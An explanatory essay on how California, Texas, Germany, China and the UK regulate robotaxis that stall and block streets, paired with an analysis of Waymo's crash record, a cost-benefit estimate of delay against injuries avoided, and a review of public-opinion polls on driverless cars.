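When a driverless car blocks a street, the law may require its operator to answer the phone, keep other cars away, let a firefighter move the vehicle, send someone to collect it, report the stop or pay a penalty. California has written these duties in unusual detail, in three stages:

- AB 1777, an act of 2024, has applied to driverless cars since July 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) gives its text.
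- The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations on April 28, 2026 that put the act into practice and add reports and sanctions.
- SB 1246, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, adds duties at the scene from July 1, 2028.

No federal rule sets a deadline for answering first responders or clearing a stalled car, and NHTSA's July 2026 letter created no such duty. Under AB 1777, federal vehicle regulations override California's where the two conflict, so a later federal rule could displace parts of the state's system.

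Some of these duties give a company a reason to prevent stalls, while others only give it a reason to end stalls sooner, which it could do without making them less frequent.

### Answering the call

AB 1777 requires each company to run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless cars are on public roads. Someone who knows the status of the whole fleet must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a voice link that connects an official standing beside it to remote staff within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, more than 100 times the new limit.

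The limit covers only the time it takes to answer a call. An answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move, as the crew of a San Francisco ladder truck found in April 2023. The DMV cannot renew a company's permit or expand its operating conditions unless the company certifies that it complies, but the act sets no fine for a slow answer.

SB 1246 deals more directly with the kind of backlog that built up in the blackout. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own planning. It must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every call or incident, unless a wider telecommunications failure outside its control has cut off the car. The effectiveness of the capacity requirement depends on the company's planning, and a plan based on earlier, smaller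 outages would have been inadequate in December 2025.

An earlier version of the bill required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three vehicles. Waymo had about one assistant for every 43 cars in early 2026, so it would have needed about 14 times as many. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the fixed ratio treated assistants and drivers alike and ignored how often cars request help.

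The ratio would have helped in a blackout, but it would have been expensive. In the earlier example of 800 cars and 30-second answers, one assistant for every three cars means 267 assistants instead of 70. They could give 534 answers a minute, just enough to keep up if every car needed help after each minute of driving. On an ordinary day, about four of them would be busy. A fixed ratio also requires a company to have just as many assistants if its software requests help less often.

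In China, transport ministry guidance from 2023 lets fully automated taxis run with remote safety staff if the city agrees, with at least one person for every three cars. But remote staff can do little for a car that has lost its connection, which may have happened in Wuhan in March 2026.

Texas has no 30-second rule. Since May 2026, companies have needed state authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. They must give the state's public safety department a plan explaining how first responders can reach the company's support staff and remove a vehicle from the road.

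### Leaving the area

AB 1777 lets an emergency official send a company a geofencing message ordering its cars to leave or avoid an area for a specified time. The company then has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet.

The California DMV's regulation, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives a company two minutes to issue the instruction to its fleet. It sets no deadline for clearing the area, although it is often described as doing so. A company could therefore meet the deadline even if one of its cars was stuck inside. The department's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), states that cars inside the area must exit and others may not enter, and that violations may lead to permit restrictions. A marked-up draft of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows that the department first defined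 the area as one where automated vehicles could not operate until the agency reopened it, then replaced this with a definition based on the company's instruction to its fleet.

This duty does the most to prevent obstructions, because a car that never enters a fire scene can't block it. It works less well in the first minutes of an emergency. At the Austin shooting in March 2026, the first help arrived within 57 seconds, before any company would have had to act on a message.

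An agency that wants to send these messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the information the agency needs. San Francisco's departments wanted their "avoid the area" alerts to feed directly into Waymo's software. AB 1777 requires only that messages use "commonly available communication methods", so it may not give the city that direct link. From 2028, SB 1246 will also require companies to acknowledge each message within two minutes.

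In the United Kingdom, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the authority that issues a permit for an automated passenger service must first consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. They can raise concerns about, for example, a narrow street or a fire station exit before the service starts, but consultation does not give them a veto.

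### Letting a responder move the car

In April 2023, a Waymo representative refused to let a San Francisco firefighter move a car that was blocking a street. If a car has an override system that lets someone on board move it, AB 1777 now requires the company to give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. Remote staff must also be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

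Under the California DMV's testing rules, the company must also publish a plan for first responders that explains how to approach the car, confirm that its automated mode is off, and get it out of the road with or without the company's help. The company must review the plan at least once a year and update it in light of incidents.

AB 1777 does not require a car to have an override, which matters for vehicles built without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's. From 2028, SB 1246 will require remote staff to be able to drive such a vehicle as responders direct, put it in neutral so that responders can move it, or switch it off and keep it still. The DMV may not allow commercial use of a vehicle that fails this requirement. AB 1777's override and voice-link rules exempt heavy goods vehicles, though their operators must still staff the telephone line.

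German law assigns the remote role to a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve manoeuvres it proposes. When the vehicle puts itself in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must promptly contact the people on board and arrange whatever is needed to make the traffic situation safe, even if the police have not called.

Letting responders take control of a stalled car shortens the stall but doesn't make stalls less likely. It also moves some of the work from the company to the fire crew. A company whose cars are easy to move might feel less pressure to send its own staff.

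### Clearing the obstruction

Writing for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the main gap in the law was that companies had no duty to provide help at the scene when their cars crashed or blocked a road, which could leave local emergency staff to deal with the problem.

SB 1246 requires companies to provide "local incident technicians" with the authority and ability to move or tow their cars. A company must send one immediately when it learns that its car is immobilized, is obstructing traffic or emergency access, or needs help at the scene to be removed safely. It must also send one immediately when an emergency official or a 911 centre asks. Emergency officials include traffic and parking enforcement officers, so a city can request a technician even when there is no fire or crash.

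The legislature removed or softened the bill's strictest requirements before passing it. Some summaries, including the one GovBuddy prints above the final text, still list the original requirements.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At least one for every three vehicles | No ratio; enough staff to respond immediately |
| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch; the DMV will write guidelines on arrival times |
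| Clearing the vehicle | Limits of 5 and 30 minutes | No general limit; a possible penalty after 30 minutes in emergencies |
| Location of remote staff | Assistants and drivers in the United States | Remote drivers only |
| Licences for remote staff | A California licence for both | Remote drivers need a licence valid for driving in California |

The last two changes matter a great deal to Waymo because its assistants in the Philippines advise the cars without driving them. The law's opening findings still state that people who give remote input must be in the United States, but the binding section covers only remote drivers.

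Reason Foundation had objected that the ten-minute limit applied regardless of geography or traffic. A technician averaging 12 mph in city traffic covers two miles in ten minutes, so a company would have needed staff waiting all over a metropolitan area. The signed law instead requires the DMV to adopt guidelines by July 1, 2028. The department must consider the location, the severity of the incident, the traffic, and the size and concentration of the fleet. It must also consider whether a company has enough technicians for several incidents at once.

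A company must immediately tell local authorities the location and condition of its affected cars if a shared failure immobilizes, or is likely to immobilize, a substantial part of its fleet in one area, and this may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency response. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to cars it cannot recover remotely. These requirements would have been useful in the 2025 blackout.

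These rules apply once the car has stopped. Other rules try to influence where it stops:

- The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for a commercial permit to describe how a failing car would, as far as practicable, move a safe distance from the active lanes.
- German law defines the minimal risk condition as a stop in the safest possible place, with appropriate regard to the traffic situation.
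- Shenzhen's 2022 regulation requires driverless cars to be able to respond to a failure by driving to a place where they do not obstruct traffic, or by reducing the risk in another way, such as slowing down or accepting remote control.

A car that reaches the kerb before it stops may not need a technician urgently, so rules about where a car stops can reduce delay more than a fast recovery crew can. But these rules are harder to enforce than limits on recovery time, because an officer can time a technician's arrival but needs the car's data to judge whether it could have reached the kerb.

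### Reporting the stop

California used to require companies to report disengagements, the times when a test car left automated mode, for example because its human driver took over. The number of disengagements is of little use for judging a car with nobody in the driver's seat. The new rules instead require reports on system failures, immobilizations and hard braking.

Under the California DMV's definition, a stop in a traffic lane counts as an immobilization only if a human has to retrieve or drive the car. An earlier draft covered any stop that required "manual intervention". The narrower wording leaves out a car that starts again after remote advice, however long it has waited, so it would exclude nearly all of Waymo's long stops in the 2025 blackout.

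This gives companies an incentive to wait for remote advice to work instead of sending a driver. A company that sends a driver to move a car after five minutes has an immobilization to report, while one that leaves the car in the lane for 20 minutes until remote advice works may have nothing to report. The reporting form adds to the uncertainty by listing a remote assistant's command as a way to remove an immobilized car, although the definition seems to exclude such cases.

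Companies with a driverless testing permit must file these reports every month. Each report gives the time, place and length of the stop, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station. Companies must also report their mileage so the DMV can calculate the number of stops per mile, which San Francisco could not do in 2023. A company applying for its first commercial permit for driverless cars must provide the immobilization data for the previous 12 months.

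A hard-braking report is due when an automated car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The company must state what kind of object triggered the braking, and "no recognized object" is one of the options. This could identify some phantom braking, but the rule has three gaps:

- It applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which leaves out many city streets.
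- It misses gentler false stops. Slowing by 15 mph in two seconds, as in many of the Tesla complaints, is an average of only 3.4 metres per second squared.
- The report does not include the distance to the vehicle behind, which largely determines how dangerous the braking was.

Both kinds of report became mandatory 120 days after the regulations took effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the effective date as April 28, 2026, so the requirement began on August 26 and the first monthly immobilization reports were due in mid-September. The DMV does not appear to have published any totals by early December.

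From 2028, SB 1246 will require companies to give the DMV quarterly records of immobilizations, obstructions and technicians' response times, and the department to publish summary statistics for each company. This is the part of the law most likely to reward fewer stops, because cities, customers and investors could compare fleets. They would still need each fleet's mileage to make the comparison fair.

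Federal reporting centres on crashes, so a robotaxi that blocks a junction for an hour without a collision need not appear in the national data. German law requires a vehicle's owner to store data on operating disruptions and interventions by the technical supervisor. Germany's federal motor authority can request the data, but this does not give the public a regular count.

### Paying for it

Starting July 1, 2026, a California DMV regulation lets police officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a robotaxi break a traffic law. The DMV announced the notices in April 2026.

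The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's driving appeared dangerous. Neither AB 1777 nor the regulation imposes a fine. Under the act, a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest the notice.

The California Legislature's May 2024 draft of AB 1777 was stricter than the version that passed. It would have required police to cite the company for a traffic violation and given the company 60 days after a judgment to fix any software error responsible. It would also have required a quarterly count of how often cars stopped automatically because their ability to drive was impaired. This count would have given companies a more direct incentive to reduce stops than the present definition of immobilization does, but it might also have discouraged necessary stops.

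The DMV's main sanction is to restrict a company's permit by reducing its fleet, operating area or hours, or by requiring a person in the car. This can cost the company much more than a traffic fine, and the department has already barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. But the main safety grounds for acting against a permit refer to an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury or "exacerbating injury". Blocking an ambulance could count as exacerbating injury. Holding up a tram for 15 minutes probably would not meet any of these grounds, unless the company had also broken a specific rule.

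SB 1246 lets city and county lawyers sue for fines of up to $5,000 for each violation of the duties to send technicians and report fleetwide failures. They may also seek up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes. The money goes to the city or county that sues. A court must weigh the severity of the violation and whether it was repeated, and may consider causes outside the company's control.

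The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, not when the car stops. Most of the timed delays in the San Francisco Fire Department's 2023 reports lasted between one and ten minutes, so the larger penalty would not have applied to them. It also would not apply if a firefighter moved the car without requesting a technician. The act sets no separate penalty when a technician arrives later than the DMV's guidelines recommend.

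A company that always sends a technician promptly can therefore have many stalls without paying anything. On the example street from the earlier delay calculation, where 1,200 vehicles arrive an hour, 100 five-minute stalls would delay other drivers by a total of about 390 vehicle-hours and might not lead to any penalty. A single 31-minute stall would delay them by a total of about 150 vehicle-hours, but it could cost the company $10,000 if it obstructed an emergency crew after a request for a technician.

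The companies' allies objected that SB 1246 duplicated newly written rules. AB 1777 took effect in July 2026, while the legislature was still debating SB 1246. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm publication, notes that the DMV's regulations do not replace the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi services. From 2028, a company whose vehicle blocks a fire engine could face enforcement by two state agencies and a city attorney.

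Supporters replied that the existing rules did not bring anyone to the scene. Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, argued that companies need clear responsibilities when their cars obstruct a road, according to his office. In *SB 1246 advances, California brings one step closer*, SEIU 1021, a local branch of the Service Employees International Union, welcomed the prospect of local fines. The California Senate's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for legislators, lists the union as the bill's source. The union also supports gig drivers, who compete with robotaxis, so it had an economic interest as well as a safety argument.

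The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246* (2026) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the DMV about $115,000 in one-time spending to write regulations. Companies bear a larger cost because they must keep technicians available. That cost depends heavily on the arrival times the DMV chooses.

Texas bars its cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin cannot set its own fines for vehicles that block ambulances. Police can cite the company responsible for the automated driving system for traffic violations, and the state can restrict or withdraw the company's authorization if its vehicles endanger the public. The United Kingdom's 2024 act lets regulators fine licensed operators, but in 2026 the government was still preparing the detailed rules and aimed to have the full system running in late 2027.

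Charging companies for every minute a car blocks a lane, starting when it stops, would encourage them to prevent stalls and remove stalled cars faster. It would also give them a reason to move a car before they know it is safe to do so, and the 2023 Cruise crash showed how dangerous that can be. Any such charge would need to exempt the time a company spends checking around and under the car after a crash.

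## Weighing fewer crashes against obstruction and delay

Supporters of robotaxis often argue that a fleet that sometimes blocks streets may still be worth having if it prevents enough injuries. Judging this argument requires estimates of how many injuries the cars prevent and how much delay they cause, and a decision about how much weight to give each. The evidence on injuries is good for one company, but the evidence on delay is poor for every company.

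### The crash record

The newest figures come from safety data Waymo publishes online. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

The main independent check is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only those a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

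| Source | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Waymo | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60 to 75%) |
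| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68 to 89%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are rough estimates from its crash counts and do not account for any error in the human figures. Teoh and colleagues' injury figure leaves out seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity. If all seven had caused an injury, the reduction would still be at least 72%.

Peer-reviewed studies also found fewer crashes and liability claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted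 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared only with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic counts for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, which excludes freeways. It then divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the total miles all such vehicles drove.

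The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Police record about 1.9 crashes per million miles nationally, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate is comparable with the 3.3 figure. Using the 1.9 figure instead would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. For crashes with any injury, it also allows for the estimated 32% that drivers never report to the police.

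These choices change the benchmarks a great deal. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas and did not weight them by where Waymo drives.

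Waymo's own injury rate is also higher in its data than in Teoh and colleagues', partly because they left out some minor complaints of pain. The percentage reduction is therefore almost the same in both, at 81 or 82%. But any attempt to weigh injuries against delay depends on the number of injury crashes avoided, which is 3.1 per million miles by Waymo's figures and 1.2 by Teoh and colleagues'.

### Criticisms of the comparison

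Waymo employees wrote most of the studies, so one complaint is that the company is evaluating itself. But federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. IIHS classified the crashes itself and still found a large reduction, although it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

Empty cars are a more substantial problem. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told a Senate committee that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involve no passengers, which lowers the injury rate however well the car drives (Hawkins 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries.

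Jang compared crashes involving occupied and empty driverless cars from several fleets. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes with an occupied car, 14% of those with an empty one, and 28% overall. Waymo's injury rate might therefore have been about 1.6 times as high if every car had carried a passenger. That would still be roughly 72% below the human benchmark, so empty cars explain part of the reduction but not most of it.

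Critics also point to the choice of roads. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo may have done more of its driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder. The published reductions also exclude freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, have prepared human benchmarks for freeways, but the company had too few freeway miles to use them.

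Evidence on deaths is still limited. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, or about six times over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. According to the California State Assembly, all companies with automated vehicles had reported a total of two deaths to federal regulators between 2021 and mid-2026. Even if both involved Waymo, a count that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

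Shaun Kildare, the research director at Chase's organization, calls Waymo's whole record "a drop in the bucket" beside the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. That objection holds for deaths but not for injuries. The certainty of the comparison depends on how many crashes would be expected in the group with fewer miles, and at the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about 1,000 injury crashes.

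Human averages include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues think comparing against these averages is a fair way to measure what robotaxis change, but caution that beating the average does not make a fleet "safe".

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the other operators' crash rates are impossible to know, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes, Zoox had 10 and the remaining companies had 10.

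### The case for tolerating obstruction

The argument that crash savings outweigh obstruction has four premises:

1. Robotaxis really do reduce injuries.
2. They do so because they are cautious, and the same caution makes them stop in the road.
3. The obstruction is small by comparison.
4. It is legitimate to set injuries against lost time.

Good evidence supports the reduction in injuries for Waymo on ordinary streets in the cities it has served longest, but for other companies the reduction is an assumption.

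The link between caution and fewer crashes is weaker than it looks. Some caution clearly prevents injuries, such as braking on uncertain evidence or staying still after a collision. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, and 97% fewer that involve no other vehicle, but a person who stayed sober, kept to the speed limit and never looked at a phone would also avoid many of those crashes without blocking streets. Many stalls do nothing for safety. In the 2025 blackout, a car that waited five minutes at a dark signal because every remote assistant was busy was no safer than one that got its answer in ten seconds.

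Waymo's figures also allow a rough comparison of crash rates before and after its cars were reported to be driving more assertively in June 2025. In its first 71.1 million driverless miles, most of which came before those reports, Waymo had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. In the 200 million miles that followed, it had about 46, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark barely changed. Waymo also changed its software, its mix of cities and possibly some counting rules over this period, so the comparison can't show that assertiveness made the cars safer. But if hesitancy had been the main source of their safety, the rate should have gone up.

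A fleet can prevent far more harm than it causes and still block streets unnecessarily. Its crash record is a good reason not to ban it, but a poor argument against requiring the company to hire more remote staff.

Governments routinely trade injuries against time. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) asks applicants for road grants to convert both to dollars and add them. In a worked example in USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a rail crossing delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, which costs about $403,000 a year. Collisions there kill seven people in ten years, which costs $9.59 million a year.

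### A break-even calculation

USDOT's dollar values for time, injuries and deaths can be used to estimate how much delay would cancel the benefit of fewer injuries. In 2024 dollars, USDOT values an hour of a traveller's time at $21.80 and preventing one death at $13.7 million. It assumes 1.52 people per vehicle, so delaying one vehicle by an hour costs about $33. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values preventing a death at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. An older guide, USDOT's *TIGER BCA Resource Guide*, sets a minor injury at 0.3% of the value of a death and a serious one at 10.5%, or about $41,000 and $1.44 million based on the $13.7 million figure.

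The calculation for a million miles, using Waymo's data and assuming one injured person per crash, goes as follows:

1. The cars avoid 3.1 injury crashes, of which 0.2 would have been serious or fatal.
2. The 0.2 serious injuries are worth about $288,000. The other 2.9, all treated as minor, are worth $119,000. The total is $407,000.
3. At $33 an hour, that equals about 12,300 vehicle-hours of delay.

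A 15-minute stall on the busy street in the earlier example causes 35 vehicle-hours of delay, so about 350 such stalls per million miles, or one every 2,850 miles, would cancel the benefit.

Delays to emergency crews should be counted separately because a few of them may be fatal. In the earlier invented example, blocking 1,000 emergency calls for two minutes each caused 1.6 deaths on average. At USDOT's value of a statistical life, each blocked call costs about $22,000, as much as 660 vehicle-hours of ordinary delay. The next table shows how many vehicle-hours of delay per million miles would cancel the benefit of fewer crashes under different assumptions.

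| Injuries avoided | Value per million miles | No emergency calls blocked | One blocked per million miles | Ten blocked per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figures, and half of human drivers' fatal crashes avoided | $542,000 | 16,400 | 15,700 | 9,700 |
| Waymo's figures | $407,000 | 12,300 | 11,600 | 5,700 |
| Teoh and colleagues' figures, with Waymo's share of serious injuries | $159,000 | 4,800 | 4,100 | None; benefit already gone |
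| Teoh and colleagues' figures, all injuries minor | $50,000 | 1,500 | 800 | None; benefit already gone |

Even before counting emergencies, the break-even point varies more than tenfold depending on the benchmark and how bad the injuries are. In the bottom row, one 15-minute stall every 23,000 miles would cancel the benefit. That row is probably too pessimistic, since some of the avoided injuries must have been serious.

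Other assumptions matter nearly as much. The calculation assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person, but Waymo's cars have carried passengers for only about 54% of their distance. If only those miles replaced private car trips, the 12,300 vehicle-hours would fall to about 6,000. The drop would be smaller if the trips replaced ordinary ride-hailing, which also has empty miles. Federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting for public transport, according to a table by Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, so an hour of delay at a bus stop costs more than an hour of delay in a car. The calculation also understates the benefit of fewer crashes, because it leaves out the repairs and traffic jams that the avoided crashes would have caused.

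If Waymo's figures are right, its cars would have to block busy streets very often to do more harm than good. Teoh and colleagues estimate a smaller safety benefit, which frequent interference with ambulances could outweigh.

### Who gains and who waits

A positive total means that the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, whether or not they actually do. The company collects the fares, but bus passengers stuck behind its car get no compensation.

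People who never ride in a Waymo also benefit from fewer crashes. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars have avoided, about a fifth would have hurt a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. But this benefit is spread across many people, and nobody can tell whether they were spared a crash. The delays are concentrated on particular streets, often ones with bus or tram routes, and the people delayed know who caused them.

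Consent is also uneven, because a passenger accepts the chance of a stall by booking the ride, but the driver behind never agreed to it. Human drivers also impose risks and delays on people who haven't consented, so lack of consent can't by itself rule out robotaxis, but it is a reason to give the people affected some say. A road project that trades time against safety usually goes through a public body that local voters can influence, whereas Texas bars its cities from regulating automated vehicles.

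An average per million miles also hides rare days when many cars stall at once. Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week in early 2026, and at the 12,300 rate the weekly benefit is worth about 49,000 vehicle-hours of delay. If each of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout had caused as much delay as a 15-minute stall on a busy street, the day's total would have been about 56,000 vehicle-hours, more than the entire fleet's benefit for a week. If each had caused as much as a five-minute stall, the total would have been about 6,200. The true figure is unknown because the dark signals had already jammed the traffic. An earthquake could be much worse, since the cars would stall when the most ambulances were trying to get through.

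The biggest gap in the public data is the stall rate. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said after the IIHS study that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video (Smart Cities Dive). The public does not have the data to judge obstruction that way. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, which compiles Waymo's filings with California's Public Utilities Commission, gives 7.1 collisions and 13 complaints per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025, but no count of stalls.

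Crash data capture only part of the harm from stopped cars. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which someone hits one of its stationary vehicles, but it excludes crashes without contact with a Waymo vehicle, to match the way police count vehicles. If a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the comparison leaves out that crash.

### Deploying before the technology is perfect

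Waiting for better cars can also do harm. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Groves modelled deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers against waiting years for much safer ones, and found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm. Waymo cites RAND's modelling when people ask why it doesn't wait until its technology is perfect.

The argument for deploying early is that even a modestly safer fleet starts preventing injuries at once. Suppose human drivers would injure 1,000 people a year on some set of trips, and an early fleet would injure 900. Waiting ten years for a fleet that injures only 200 a year would mean 1,000 more injuries. If the early fleet would have improved just as fast, the later one never makes up for them.

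This depends on the early fleet being safer, which is hard to know in advance. Regulators can now check Waymo's safety because of its mileage, but they can't check other companies'. A fleet that turned out 10% worse than human drivers would cause 1,000 extra injuries over the same decade.

Early deployment can also provoke a backlash. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes. If one bad crash delays the whole industry by several years, a company that deployed too soon may have caused more injuries than it prevented. Kildare accepts that people also drive onto railway tracks, but objects that a car with billions of dollars of development behind it "should be better than the worst of our drivers".

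Waymo's cars are already on the road, so waiting to deploy them is no longer an option. The company estimated that its fleet, driving 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days (Hawkins). By that estimate, taking the whole fleet off the road for six months would mean about 23 more such crashes. Requiring Waymo to publish its stalls per mile, or to fix its handling of school buses before it expands, would sacrifice little or none of that safety benefit.

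## What the public tolerates from driverless cars

Even if robotaxis do more good than harm, they need the public to tolerate them. The headline survey figures that seem to show most Americans oppose driverless cars often combine four attitudes: fear of crashes, annoyance at obstruction, willingness to ride, and support for restrictions. These attitudes don't always go together. For example, someone might enjoy riding in a robotaxi and still want the city to fine the company when one blocks a bus.

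### Four attitudes in one survey

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) covers all four, at least roughly, with the same respondents. YouGov surveyed 1,112 adult US citizens online from May 1 to 5, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points.

| Attitude | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of crashes | Which is safer to ride in today | 65% a car with an average driver, 7% a driverless car |
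| Annoyance at obstruction | "Overly cautious driving" as a drawback of driverless taxis | 13% selected it |
| Willingness to ride | Wanting to ride in a driverless car | 36% would or already have, 55% would not |
| Support for restrictions | How much regulation there should be | 71% more, 6% less |
| Support for restrictions | Allowing driverless taxis in the respondent's town | 31% support, 51% oppose |

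Many people fear walking near driverless cars as well as riding in them. In a city with driverless cars, 62% of respondents would feel unsafe as pedestrians, compared with 26% in a city without them.

The low figure for overcautious driving is weak evidence that people don't mind it. YouGov asked about the drawbacks of riding in a driverless taxi, not waiting behind one. Only 19% of respondents said such taxis operated in their town, so most had probably never been stuck behind one. Some of the 53% who chose "difficulty handling unexpected situations" may also have been thinking of cars that freeze.

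At least a fifth of respondents want more regulation but do not oppose robotaxis in their town, since 71% want more regulation and 51% oppose the cars there.

### The 81% who are concerned

A poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026) found that 81% of American adults were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 42% were "very concerned". The research company Big Village surveyed 2,023 adults online from March 4 to 8, 2026.

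In the same poll, 83% were concerned about sharing the road with large tractor-trailers. Americans have done so for decades, so people can be concerned about a vehicle and still tolerate it. The poll also found that 61% thought minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles.

The sponsor has an interest in the result because it lobbies for federal safety standards and against mass exemptions from existing ones. It published the poll while Congress was debating a transport bill. It also reports some results in two forms, such as support for a "vision test" for driverless cars, which was 76% overall but 92% "among those with a stated position", a group that leaves out roughly one respondent in six. None of this makes the 81% wrong, but that figure measures concern rather than opposition.

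Concern has grown since the group's 2018 poll, in which 64% were concerned, according to TechYes. Driverless cars were hypothetical for nearly everyone then.

A Texas poll has a similar sponsor, the campaign group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 36% of respondents in Austin considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Between 72% and 79% supported mandatory fines for companies. Fines are popular, but the group campaigns for accountability, so its poll is not the best measure of how much support they have.

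### Who would ride

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car and 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't.

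Even when YouGov (2025) asked 1,002 adults to suppose that price and convenience were equal, 78% chose a taxi with a human driver and 9% chose a driverless one.

Reluctance is common elsewhere too. In June 2026, 29% of 1,053 Londoners supported introducing automated passenger vehicles in the city and 42% opposed it, according to the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* describes Britons as the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Toronto residents would let Waymo test its cars only with a human behind the wheel, according to Wilson's *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (2026).

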